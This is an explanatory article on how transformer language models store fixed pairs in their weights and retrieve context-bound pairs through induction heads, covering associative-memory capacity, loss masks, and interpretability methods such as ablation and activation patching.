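# What a language model can memorise in its weights and what it must work out from the prompt: induction heads, pair binding and loss masks

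## What does it mean to know something in the weights or from the context?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next piece of text is. The result depends on the model's weights and the prompt. The weights are numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterwards. The prompt is the text the model receives while it runs. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a browser tool for inspecting models, points out that a single run has no other source of information. If the output links two items, the link came from the weights, the prompt or both.

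"France" and "Paris" are a fixed pair, a key and a value that go together in every text. Training can therefore store the link, and a model that has stored it gives "Paris" a high probability when the prompt asks for the capital of France. The prompt "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob" lists people, each followed by a trait, and then repeats a name, so the continuation that fits is "tall". Earlier training text can't supply this answer, because in the next prompt Bob may be friendly and Alice tall. "Bob" and "tall" are a context-bound pair, one that holds within a single prompt and may change in the next.

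In-weights learning means answering from associations stored in the weights, and in-context learning means answering from information in the prompt, with the weights unchanged. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction. Some authors use "in-context learning" more broadly. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) applies it to any improvement in prediction as a text goes on, and measures it by comparing the error at the 500th token with the error at the 50th.

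Ordinary text mixes the two kinds of pair. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "Alan", which in computer science books often comes before "Turing" but sometimes before "Baker". The same paper treats rare words as a supply so large that none appears twice in training, so there is nothing to store in the weights. Other prompts need both the weights and the context. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) uses the prompt "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt", where the list shows which relation to apply but the answer, "Cairo", has to come from the weights. The paper calls such a task abstractive because its answer does not appear in the prompt. The line about Alice and Bob, whose answer is in the prompt, is extractive.

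### From tokens to a prediction

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words (Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model, splits "Colosseum" into four). For simplicity, we count each word in the two running examples as one token. For each token, the model looks up an embedding, which is a long list of numbers set during training. It also uses information about the token's position.

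The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream at that position, a running state that later components read from and add to. The model consists of layers, each with an attention module and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Since both only add to the stream, its state after any layer is a plain sum. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write it as follows, leaving aside a rescaling step:

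h(ℓ) = h(0) + Σ ( Attn(k) + MLP(k) ), for k = 1 to ℓ

Here h(0) is the embedding, and Attn(k) and MLP(k) are what the two parts of layer k have added.

Attention moves information between positions. Each attention module contains several heads that work in parallel. At every position a head multiplies the residual vector by three weight matrices, which gives a query, a key and a value. It then compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones. The dot product of query and key, divided by the square root of their dimension, is a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The head averages the values with these weights, multiplies the average by a fourth matrix and adds the result to the stream. If the head at the final "Bob" puts nearly all its weight on the position of "tall", then nearly all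 it adds is information about "tall". (An attention key is a vector inside a head, and has nothing to do with the key of a pair such as "France".)

An MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the residual vector by one matrix, usually producing a much longer vector, applies a simple nonlinear function to every number, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the original length. Barez and colleagues, summarising earlier work, say that attention mostly routes information across positions, while MLPs often transform it and retrieve stored facts.

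The output layer multiplies the final vector by a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every token a score, called its logit, and another softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The model does this at every position, not only the last. To write a longer text, the program chooses a token, appends it and runs the model again.

Without attention heads, a model could still handle the "France" example but not the "Bob" one. At the token "France", the MLPs could raise the probability of "Paris" using only the vector for "France" and their own weights. At the final "Bob", the model would have no access to "tall" or "friendly", so apart from any effect of position, it would give the same output as after "Bob" in any other text. Context-bound pairs therefore require attention. The best-studied component that handles them is the induction head, an attention head that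 finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and promotes the token that followed it. Fixed pairs often involve attention too. In "The capital of France is", a head has to carry information about "France" to the last word before the model can predict "Paris" there.

### What training scores, and what a loss mask removes

During training the model processes existing text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the tokens that really come next get higher probabilities. The quantity that the algorithm lowers is the loss. For a text of L tokens, Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs*, write the standard loss as

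loss = −(1/L) Σ log P(token i, given tokens 1 to i−1)

The sum has one term for each predicted token. With natural logarithms, a token that the model gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, and a token that it gave 0.01 adds about 4.6. Each term contributes separately to the change in the weights.

The training text "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob tall" supplies five loss terms, one for each word after the first. When "friendly" first follows "Alice", and when "tall" first follows "Bob", a model can do no better than spread its probability over plausible traits. The earlier words determine only the final "tall", so just one of the five terms rewards the model for looking up a pair in the prompt.

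A loss mask deletes some of the terms. It is a list of zeros and ones, G, with one entry per token, and the loss becomes

masked loss = −(1/|G|) Σ G(i) log P(token i, given tokens 1 to i−1)

where |G| is the number of ones. Hans and colleagues set a pseudo-random share of the entries to zero, for example one in four, to keep models from reproducing training texts word for word. Other masks follow the content. Şahin and colleagues drop the term for any token that completes a two-token sequence already seen in the same text. Applied to the Alice and Bob line, that rule removes the final "tall" and keeps the other four terms. When Muşat and colleagues train a small transformer on lists of items and labels, they score only the answer to the final query, and this keeps the last "tall" and removes everything else. The two masks leave the model with the same sentence to read and with opposite parts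 of it to learn from.

If a mask removes the loss term for the first "tall", the model still receives "tall" as input. Attention heads at later positions can still copy from it, and the loss on later tokens still shapes how the model represents it. The mask only stops training from rewarding or penalising the prediction of "tall" from "Alice friendly Bob".

Hiding a token from the model is different from leaving it out of the loss. If someone cuts the first "tall" out of the text, or blocks attention to its position, the model cannot find the answer when it reaches the final "Bob". Some training methods drop random tokens from the input. Hans and colleagues distinguish their method from these because the model processes the whole unaltered text and only the scoring leaves tokens out. The word "mask" can be confusing because engineers also speak of a causal mask in attention, which does hide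 tokens. It stops each position from reading the ones after it, but does not affect which predictions count towards the loss.

### Telling the two apart from the outside

A correct answer alone does not show whether a model used its weights or the prompt. After "France Paris Italy Rome France", a model may produce "Paris" because it has stored France's capital in its weights or because it has copied the word from the prompt. Experimenters therefore use prompts for which the two sources would give different answers.

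| Test | Example prompt | Answer from the weights | Answer from the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No context | France | Paris | none available |
| Pairs never seen in training | Alice friendly Bob tall Bob | none stored | tall |
| Familiar pairs swapped | France Rome Italy Paris France | Paris | Rome |

The no-context test withholds the answer from the prompt, though the prompt may still contain material that does not help. *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022) describes sequences of eight labelled images followed by a query image from a different class, whose label the model could know only from training. *Contrast Matters* (2026) compares a model's predictions under empty and random contexts, and uses their similarity to measure in-weights learning.

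Success on this test is good evidence of a stored pair, but failure is harder to interpret. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, trained two-layer transformers on pairs of images and labels. The networks scored barely above chance when the right label was missing from the prompt, but by the end of training they reached 98.7% (chance was 50%) when it was present but attached to the wrong image. The weights held the link between image and label, but the networks could use it only to choose among labels already in the prompt. Singh and colleagues call this hybrid context-constrained in-weights learning.

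Testing with unseen pairs removes any help from memory. The 2022 image experiments used classes held out from training and reassigned their labels at random for every sequence. Language models are usually tested on a repeated string of random tokens. Şahin and colleagues, for instance, present 25 random tokens and then the first 24 again, and check whether the model predicts the 25th. Olsson and colleagues prefer random strings because a head that merely favours plausible continuations gains no advantage on them. In the Alice and Bob line, however, chance accuracy is 50%, because a model can copy either trait at random without matching traits to people. A fair test therefore also includes a question about Alice. *Contrast Matters* scores the tendency to copy labels separately from in-context learning.

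When a prompt swaps familiar pairs, the model's answers show whether it follows the prompt or its training. Singh and colleagues score this from 0, where the model always follows the pairing from training, to 1, where it always follows the prompt. Large models often score in between. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) reports that language models usually do significantly worse with swapped labels than with the normal ones, so the familiar meaning still influences their answers. The outcome can also vary between pairs in one model. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024) describes a model fine-tuned on the home cities of invented people. When the prompt named another city, "Kjheergg", the model gave that city for a person called Vzbiik, but for Trrrrqe it gave the city from fine-tuning. Without the fine-tuning, the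 model followed the prompt in both cases.

### Looking inside the model

Behavioural tests can show whether an answer came from the weights or the prompt, but not which heads or MLPs produced it. Researchers identify those components by intervening on the model itself.

Ablation removes a component, by setting its output to zero or to its average over many texts, and measures what gets worse. A useful ablation includes a control. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers zeroed all the induction heads in three models that were predicting artificial token sequences. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, and the one with 3 billion did much worse but stayed above chance. Zeroing the same number of other heads, picked at random, made little or no difference. Such a result shows that the model needed those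 heads for that task, but not what the heads compute. A small drop doesn't prove that a component was inactive, because backup heads may compensate for its removal. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) cites a finding that the backup made up about 70% of the lost effect. Zero is also an arbitrary value that the rest of the network may never have received in training, so Heimersheim and Nanda consider the average slightly more principled.

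Activation patching swaps in a value from another run instead. For the context-bound example, one could run the model on "Alice tall Bob friendly Bob" and save one head's output at the last position, then run the model on "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob" with the saved output in place of the head's own. If the logit for "friendly" rises relative to the logit for "tall", the saved output carried information about which trait belongs to Bob. Both prompts contain the same words, so the presence of those words cannot explain the change.

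Patching a value from a run that shows the behaviour into a run that lacks it tests whether the value is enough to restore the behaviour. Patching in the other direction tests whether the behaviour depends on that value. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize": a head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron combines the two words. Corrupting the head's output breaks the completion, but restoring only that output in a run on random words doesn't produce "Prize", because "Peace" is still missing. Patching also tests only what differs between the chosen prompts. Comparing "The Colosseum is in" with "The Louvre is in" can locate parts that process the landmark, but it misses parts that do the same work in both sentences. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that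 the choice of metric and corruption method could also change the interpretation of the results.

A third technique reads the model's activations without changing them. Because the residual stream is a sum, we can multiply a single head's contribution by the output layer's matrix to see which tokens it raises directly. When applied to the whole stream at an intermediate layer, this method is called the logit lens. Barez and colleagues stress that its readings are correlational. A token may be recoverable from a vector even if later layers never use the vector that way, and a vector may strongly affect the output even if the relevant token doesn't rank first. Lincroft and colleagues show an example of the second case in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower. In the reading of the layer 20 vector for "Tower", "France" ranked first and "Paris" third. But when they patched that vector into "The Colosseum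 is in the city of", the model's answer changed from "Rome" to "Paris".

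## How do weights hold a fixed pair, and where do they run out?

The simplest way for weights to link "France" with "Paris" is a single matrix that turns the vector for "France" into the vector for "Paris". A matrix that does this for a list of pairs is called an associative memory. Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, trace the idea to neural models of the early 1970s. Theorists now use it to study how language models recall facts.

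### One matrix, many pairs

Give each pair i a key vector k_i and a value vector v_i, both with d numbers and length 1. The outer product v_i k_iᵀ is a d × d matrix, and the memory is the sum of these matrices over all p pairs:

W = v_1 k_1ᵀ + v_2 k_2ᵀ + … + v_p k_pᵀ

To look up pair j, we multiply W by k_j. Each k_iᵀ k_j is a single number, the dot product of two keys, so the result is

W k_j = v_j + Σ v_i (k_i · k_j), for all i other than j

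The first term is the right value. The rest is interference from the other values, each weighted by the overlap between its key and k_j. If all the keys are at right angles to one another, the interference is zero. But d dimensions allow only d such keys, so in a memory with more than d pairs, some keys must overlap.

It can tolerate quite a lot, because the model does not need to reproduce v_j exactly. It only needs to pick the right token. As in the output layer, it takes the dot product of W k_j with every value vector and chooses the highest score. Here is an example in two dimensions:

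| Pair | Key | Value |
|---|---|---|
| France, Paris | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Italy, Rome | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Japan, Tokyo | (−0.6, −0.8) | (−0.8, −0.6) |

The sum of the three outer products is a matrix with rows (0.48, 1.64) and (1.36, 0.48). Japan's key has a dot product of −0.6 with France's, so a lookup of "France" gives (0, 1) − 0.6 × (−0.8, −0.6) = (0.48, 1.36) instead of (0, 1). Paris still scores highest, at 1.36 against 0.48 for Rome and −1.20 for Tokyo. The other two lookups also succeed, so a matrix of four numbers holds three pairs in two dimensions.

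Now add Spain, with key (0.8, 0.6), and Madrid, with value (−0.6, 0.8). The rows of W become (0, 1.28) and (2.00, 0.96), and the scores are:

| Lookup | Paris | Rome | Tokyo | Madrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | **2.00** | 0.00 | −1.20 | 1.60 |
| Italy | 0.96 | **1.28** | −1.60 | 0.00 |
| Japan | −1.97 | −1.02 | **2.00** | −0.96 |
| Spain | **2.18** | 0.77 | −1.92 | 1.28 |

The memory now gives Paris as the capital of Spain. No other 2 × 2 matrix would get all four right. Spain's key is 0.8 times France's plus 0.6 times Italy's, so any matrix maps it to 0.8 times France's output plus 0.6 times Italy's. With these value vectors, if France's output selects Paris and Italy's selects Rome, that sum cannot select Madrid.

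Real models have thousands of dimensions, where two random directions are almost at right angles. With d = 1,024, the dot product of two random unit vectors is typically about 0.03, and the many small interference terms largely cancel. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, proved that with random vectors the plain sum W can store a number of pairs proportional to d², the number of weights in the matrix, up to logarithmic factors. If the keys were exactly at right angles, W could store only d pairs. A single step of gradient descent on a simple loss produces this W, so training can easily find it. The proof assumes that no two keys share a value. If many do, the capacity of a linear memory may fall to about d pairs.

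### From one matrix to an MLP

An MLP can also work as an associative memory. Its output for an input x is a sum over its m hidden neurons:

MLP(x) = Σ σ(w_i · x) v_i

Each neuron compares x with a stored pattern w_i, applies the nonlinear function σ to the match, and adds the vector v_i in proportion to the result. A suitable σ can make strong matches count for much more than weak ones. In Nichani and colleagues' construction, many neurons together multiply each stored value by a power of the overlap between keys. If the power is three, an overlap of 0.1 multiplies the value by 0.001, while an exact match still multiplies it by 1. The number of pairs that such an MLP can store grows with m × d, again in proportion to its number of weights.

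This resemblance shaped the early search for facts inside trained models. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) recount in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* that Geva and colleagues interpreted MLP layers as key-value memories in 2021. In 2022, Meng and colleagues used causal interventions, the family of methods that includes activation patching, to identify middle-layer MLPs as the main store of links between subjects and their attributes. Later work by Geva's group found that attention moves the subject and MLPs do the lookup.

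If a layer is an associative memory, one more outer product should be enough to change a fact. Meng and colleagues edited facts this way, with rank-one updates to MLP weights. The simplest such update adds (v_new − W k) kᵀ to W, after which a lookup of k returns exactly v_new. If we use it to correct Spain in the example above, the lookup of "Spain" gives Madrid, but France's key overlaps with Spain's by 0.8 and so receives 0.8 of the correction. "France" now gives Madrid too, with a score of 1.38 against 0.90 for Paris. Practical editors use more careful updates, but they also have to deal with overlapping keys.

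Several later results qualify the view that MLPs store facts. An edit may not remove the old fact. *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues, 2026) cites work that recovered supposedly deleted facts from hidden states or with rephrased questions. It also cites a 2026 finding that masking under 10% of the edited weights reversed more than 70% of edits.

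Nichani and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer can store facts in either its attention matrices or its MLP, as long as one of them is large enough. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested this by training models without MLP layers. After 1,000 exposures to each fact, these models stored as much per parameter as ordinary ones. After 100 exposures, ordinary models stored more than 1.5 times as much per parameter, so MLPs seem to help a model learn facts quickly even when it can store those facts without them.

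Ravfogel and colleagues go further and describe a model whose MLP holds no particular facts. They trained one-layer transformers on N subjects, each with one attribute for each of R relations, and let training adjust the embeddings. Each subject's embedding came to resemble a sum of the vectors for all its attributes, and the MLP used the relation in the prompt to select one of them. To test this, they froze the MLP and gave the subjects new embeddings that encoded new facts. The MLP retrieved these facts without further training, which a lookup table of the old ones could not have done. These were small models with one token per subject. In a large model, where a name often spans several tokens, such a vector would have to form in the early or middle layers, and the evidence for that is still preliminary.

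The same paper shows that following a chain of pairs takes a larger model than looking up a single pair. To answer a question such as "Who is the mother of the wife of x?" in a single pass, a model needs either an MLP wide enough to hold all N × R facts or embeddings whose size grows exponentially with the length of the chain. If the model can write out the intermediate answers, it needs to be only slightly larger than it would for a single lookup.

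### How many pairs fit?

When d is large, a single matrix can retrieve all p pairs of random keys and values if p ln p / d² is below 1/2, but no matrix can if it is above. *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard, 2026) derives this exact limit for a simplified version of the problem, and Barnfield and colleagues proved it for the original.

A rough calculation shows where the formula comes from. The right value has a score of about 1. The score of a wrong value is a sum of p small random terms, each of size about 1/d, so it varies around zero with a standard deviation of √p/d. There are nearly p wrong values, so the largest of their scores is about √(2 ln p) standard deviations above zero, or √(2p ln p)/d. The right value has the highest score if this is less than 1, that is, if d² is greater than 2p ln p.

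With d = 1,024 the matrix has 1,048,576 weights, and solving p ln p = 524,288 gives p ≈ 48,600 pairs, nearly fifty times the 1,024 pairs that keys at right angles would allow. (The logarithm is natural. With base 10 or base 2 the answer would be quite different.)

This is the limit for the best possible matrix. In the plain sum of outer products, the scores of the right values also fluctuate, and the lowest falls about √(2 ln p) standard deviations below the average. The average gap therefore has to be twice as wide, which makes the limit four times lower, at p ln p / d² = 1/8, or about 13,800 pairs. The optimal matrix avoids this by keeping the score of each right value just above those of its strongest rivals. Giorlandino and colleagues trained matrices by gradient descent and found that these matrices stored even more than the formula predicts, because convergence to the theoretical limit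 is slow. A correction that Barnfield and colleagues conjecture would raise the figure for d = 1,024 to roughly 70,000 pairs.

The logarithm comes from requiring the right value to rank first. Barnfield and colleagues also analyse a weaker requirement, that it rank near the top. By their formula, a matrix with d = 1,024 could store about 129,000 pairs and still rank the right value in the top 1% of candidates for nearly every key. That could be enough inside a transformer, where later layers can narrow the list.

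To compare different kinds of memory, we count the bits each one stores. A value picked at random from D possibilities contains log₂ D bits of information, so a model must store that many bits to reproduce it reliably. The linear memory holds about 0.72 bits per weight at its threshold.

Complete language models hold more. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on biographies of up to 20 million invented people. The random details about each person (birth date, birth city, university, degree subject, employer and pronoun) came to 47.6 bits. The researchers used each model's loss on the names and these details to calculate how much it had stored. For models with 1 million to 500 million parameters, capacity peaked at about 2 bits per parameter and never exceeded 2.3. Depth, width and the wording of the biographies had little effect. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could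 hold 14 billion bits, more than the researchers' estimate for English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) report a higher figure in *How much do language models memorize?*. They trained models of 100,000 to 20 million parameters on sequences of 64 random tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, and because the tokens are random, a model can predict them better than chance only by memorising them. As the dataset grew, the total memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. They regard this as a lower bound, since gradient descent may miss better solutions. Doubling the numerical precision from 16 to 32 bits per parameter raised average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

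Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, dispute the linear relationship between parameters and stored facts. They trained one-layer transformers on random facts of the form subject, relation, object, and searched for the narrowest model that could recall every one. They tuned the training settings much more thoroughly than earlier researchers and allowed up to 40,000 exposures per fact. Between 45 and 49,920 facts, the necessary width d grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts N:

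d = 2.756 ln(N + 80.6) − 10.09

The number of facts rose more than a thousandfold while the width grew from about 3 to 19. A statistical test rejected both a linear relationship and a power law. At the largest size, the model had just 4,617 parameters outside its embedding table.

Those 4,617 parameters cannot hold all the facts, which come to about 700,000 bits. Even at 32 bits each, the parameters have room for only about 148,000. Most of the information must be in the embedding table, which has one row per entity and so grew with the dataset to about 316,000 numbers. When Basareh and colleagues count every parameter, they find 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter for the six largest datasets, close to Allen-Zhu and Li's result. Their logarithm describes how wide the model must be, but total storage still grows roughly in proportion to the amount of information.

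Another of their experiments supports this reading. They kept the number of facts at 9,216 but changed how many entities shared them. With 9,216 entities and one relation, a width of 6 was enough. With 96 entities and 96 relations, the embedding table had only 192 rows, so the rest of the model had to grow, and it needed a width of 45. By our calculation, the information per parameter hardly changed, at about 2.2 bits in the first case and 1.8 in the second.

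Some theorems show that about √N parameters can memorise N facts. Nichani and colleagues point out that these constructions need about √N bits of precision per parameter, so the total number of bits is still proportional to N.

A random table that maps each of 10,000 tokens to any of the same 10,000 tokens takes about 133,000 bits to store, or log₂ 10,000 ≈ 13.3 bits per token. If the map is one-to-one, each choice rules out a value for the other tokens, so the table needs only log₂(10,000!), or about 118,500 bits. At 2 bits per parameter, 133,000 bits take up about 66,000 parameters, so a model with 7 billion parameters could hold over 100,000 such tables.

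### Pairs that follow a rule

These requirements apply to random pairs. Many pairs in language follow a rule, and a model that has learned the rule does not have to store each case. English speakers can form "jumped" from "jump", but they have to memorise that "go" becomes "went". Basareh and colleagues found that a narrower model could hold the same number of facts when the relations were symmetric, so that "a is a sibling of b" implied the reverse.

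Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, built a mathematical model to study whether one network can both learn a rule and store the exceptions. Each training example is a random vector with a label of +1 or −1. A hidden linear rule determines the label for most examples, and a coin toss determines it for the remaining fraction ε, which are the facts. The training data does not mark which examples are facts. The network has to apply the rule to new examples and also return the right label for every fact it has seen.

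Nothing in the training data distinguishes the facts from errors in the labels. The usual advice for noisy labels is to constrain the network so that it does not fit them, which helps it learn the rule but prevents it from memorising the facts. Farné and colleagues found that a simple linear classifier could not do both well at any setting. Some much larger nonlinear models fitted the facts almost perfectly and applied the rule nearly as well as possible.

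Their explanation resembles the associative memory. Predictions in these models depend on the similarity ρ between the new input and each training example, and for their analysis the relevant formula reduces to

K(ρ) = a ρ + b ρ²

Two unrelated inputs in many dimensions have a ρ close to zero, and ρ² is far smaller. When the input is a repeated training example, ρ is 1. The squared term is therefore almost zero except on repeated examples, so it works as a lookup table for exceptions. The linear term adds up weak evidence from all the examples and recovers the rule. The balance between a and b determines how well a model can learn the rule and memorise the exceptions together, and not every nonlinear model has a suitable balance.

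### How often must a pair appear?

How much a model memorises depends on how often it sees each fact in training. The figure of 2 bits per parameter applies when a model sees each fact 1,000 times. After 100 exposures, Allen-Zhu and Li measured about 1 bit. The wording can vary between exposures, as biographies that a language model had rewritten 40 times gave nearly the same capacity as those built from templates. They also cite their earlier finding that a model trained on a single wording can recite a fact but almost never use it to answer a question.

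Other text competes for the same weights. In one experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part of useful biographies with seven parts of text about other invented people, which the model had little chance to learn. The capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20 at 100 exposures, but by only 1.3 at 1,000. Adding a special token to the start of every useful text, comparable to the name of a reliable website, reduced the twentyfold loss to a twofold one, even without any explanation of what the token meant.

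In real text a few facts appear constantly and most appear rarely. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested 93 models with published weights, ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, on facts at seven levels of obscurity. Accuracy rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of model size. Li's explanation is that each increase in size lets a model store slightly rarer facts. Newer models do better on reasoning tests but had no measurable advantage on these facts over older models of the same size, which is what we would expect if facts take up a fixed amount of room. An estimate of a single model's size from its accuracy may be wrong by a factor of about three.

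A model can also lose a pair it has stored. O'Neill and colleagues taught a 4-billion-parameter model twenty invented facts, one at a time. For each fact, they trained a small set of additional weights and merged it into the model before starting the next. The training text either repeated the same statement in two formats or gave 24 varied examples, such as paraphrases, questions and applications. Right after the twentieth fact, they tested the model on the first nineteen. It answered 1% of the questions correctly when trained on repeated statements and 46% when trained on varied examples.

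How well the model remembered a fact depended on how it learned later facts. In a further experiment, O'Neill and colleagues taught it one fact, using either varied examples or repeated statements, and then taught it ten others. Accuracy on the original fact was between 44% and 48% when the ten used varied examples, but between 8% and 9% when they used repeated statements. How the model had learned the original fact made no clear difference.

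Much of what the model seemed to have forgotten was still in its weights. Among facts taught by repetition for which every answer was now wrong, the log-probability of a sentence stating the fact had typically kept 69% of its increase from training. Of the wrong answers, 69% contained content from a fact the model had learned later. This fits an associative memory, which returns the value with the highest score, so a value can still be stored when another is returned in its place. The evidence is indirect, because O'Neill and colleagues did not show that the lost answers could be recovered. Repeated statements also changed the weights more than varied examples did, which may account for some of the difference between the two methods. Even the gentler training, with varied examples, lowered average accuracy on unrelated test questions from 81% to 62% after twenty facts.

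### Pairs that change with every prompt

More parameters and more exposures can overcome the limits above, but they can't help with a pair that changes every time. Suppose each prompt lists the same n names, each followed by one of the same n traits, and the pairing is randomly reshuffled for every prompt. The prompt then repeats one name, and the model has to predict its trait. A short argument shows how well a model can do if it relies on its weights and cannot read the pairing in the prompt.

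1. The weights are fixed before the prompt arrives, and the shuffle does not depend on anything in training. The weights therefore contain no information about this prompt's pairing.
2. The predictor cannot read the pairing. It may know which names and traits are present and which name the prompt repeats, but all of this is the same whichever way the shuffle turned out.
3. Every shuffle is equally likely. Given everything the predictor knows, each of the n traits is correct with probability 1/n.

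The predictor assigns the traits probabilities q_1 to q_n, which add up to at most 1. By the third step, its average loss is

−(1/n) (ln q_1 + ln q_2 + … + ln q_n)

Because the probabilities can't sum to more than 1, the average loss is lowest only when every trait gets the same probability, 1/n. The loss is then ln n. With two traits, the minimum is ln 2 ≈ 0.69, whereas a predictor that always gives one trait a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1 averages 1.20. The minimum is 2.30 with ten traits and 4.61 with a hundred.

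This argument doesn't depend on the number of parameters or the amount of training. Suppose the model had room to store every possible answer key. Ten names and ten traits allow 3,628,800 pairings, and each takes about 21.8 bits to store. A complete list would therefore take about 79 million bits, or about 40 million parameters at 2 bits each, which is small by current standards. But the predictor still has no information about which entry applies to the current prompt, so its loss stays at 2.30.

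An attention head can behave just like this predictor. In "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", a head that attends equally to both traits narrows the answer to "friendly" or "tall" without favouring either, so the model's loss stays at ln 2. If a model's average loss on freshly shuffled prompts is below ln n, it must be getting some information about the pairing from the prompt.

The argument depends on its premises, and changing them lets the weights back in:

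- If some pairings are more likely than others, the weights can store the tendency. When Bob is tall in 70% of prompts, the minimum loss for a question about Bob falls from 0.69 to 0.61.
- If the prompts draw on a fixed set of recurring pairings, the weights can store the whole set. The model then needs only a clue to which pairing is in use, and a single name and trait may be enough. (How many different pairings training must include before a model stops memorising them is a question about the data.)
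- If training repeats the same prompts, a model can memorise their answers one by one. Its loss on those prompts may fall towards zero while its loss on new ones stays at ln n or above.
- If a prompt asks about every name in turn and reveals each answer, the model can cross off the traits already used. For ten names this lowers the average loss from 2.30 to 1.51, even if the model never looks at who has which trait.

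The weights still matter when every pairing is new. They cannot store the answer, but they can store a procedure for finding it in the prompt, and the same procedure works for every shuffle.

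## What do the weights of an induction head store?

The procedure for "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob" takes two attention heads in different layers. Olsson and colleagues describe a circuit that continues any text of the form A B … A with B. Here A is "Bob" and B is "tall".

1. In an early layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one just before it. At "tall" it takes the vector for "Bob", transforms it and adds the result to the residual stream. The position of "tall" now carries a tag that means "Bob came before", next to the vector for "tall" itself. In the same way, "friendly" gets the tag "Alice came before".
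2. In a later layer, the induction head turns the final "Bob" into a query that matches the tag "Bob came before". Only the position of "tall" has this tag, so nearly all the attention goes there.
3. The induction head takes the value at that position and adds a vector to the stream at the final "Bob", which raises the logit for "tall". This last step is inductive copying.

The tag determines where the induction head attends, and the word at that position determines what it copies. Neither step requires the two words to have appeared side by side in training, so the circuit works just as well on a pair of random tokens.

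Some models get the same result in another way. In GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a head in an earlier layer that attends to earlier occurrences of the current token and copies their position. The induction head then shifts that position forward by one and attends there.

### Why the circuit needs two layers

An attention score depends only on the vectors at two positions. In the first layer, the vector at "tall" contains the embedding of "tall" and perhaps its position, but nothing about the word before it. The score between the final "Bob" and "tall" would therefore be the same if the word before "tall" were "Alice". A head in an earlier layer has to add the tag for the preceding word to the vector at "tall" before a later head can match it with the final "Bob".

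Olsson and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the architecture. They let each head blend the key at position j with the key before it:

new key(j) = s · key(j) + (1 − s) · key(j−1)

Training sets s, a number between 0 and 1. The blended key contains information about the previous token, so a head no longer needs a tag from an earlier layer. With this change, one-layer models learned to make much better use of long contexts, which ordinary one-layer models never did. Deeper models learned to do this earlier in training than usual.

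A very large single layer could still perform induction without the blending. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) proves how large it would have to be. In the proof, a sender holds k bits and a receiver wants only bit i. Together they write a sequence in which a marker precedes each bit. The marker is "?" before bit i and 0 before the others, and the sequence ends with another "?". A model that performs induction correctly must answer with bit i.

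In a one-layer model, each head's output at the last position is a weighted average over the sequence, and each token's contribution depends only on that token, its position and the final "?". The sender can therefore compute the bits' share of the average without knowing i. The receiver adds the markers' share and computes the answer. With h heads, m dimensions and p bits of precision, the sender's message takes about h × m × p bits. A message that lets the receiver recover any of the k bits must have at least k bits, so h × m × p has to grow in proportion to the length of the text. With two layers, a fixed number of heads and dimensions is enough, and the precision only has to grow with the logarithm of the length.

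The theorem does not rule out a large one-layer model that handles short texts, but small ones fail even on those. Song, Xu and Zhong (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, trained models on sequences of 64 tokens that contained the same random segment twice. A two-layer model with one head per layer learned to copy the segment, and it could still do so when the token frequencies were different and the segments were longer than in training. A one-layer model learned only which tokens were common.

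### How to find an induction head

To find induction heads in a trained model, researchers give it N random tokens followed by the same N tokens again. They then measure where each head attends during the second copy. *Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models* (2026) writes the prefix-matching score as

PM = 1/(N−1) · Σ a(t, t−N+1), for t = N+1 to 2N−1

where a(t, j) is the attention weight from position t to position j. The token at position t first appeared at position t−N, so t−N+1 is the position that followed it. In "cup moon rope cup moon rope", N is 3. The score averages the attention from the second "cup" to the first "moon" and from the second "moon" to the first "rope". If these weights are 0.9 and 0.7, the head scores 0.8.

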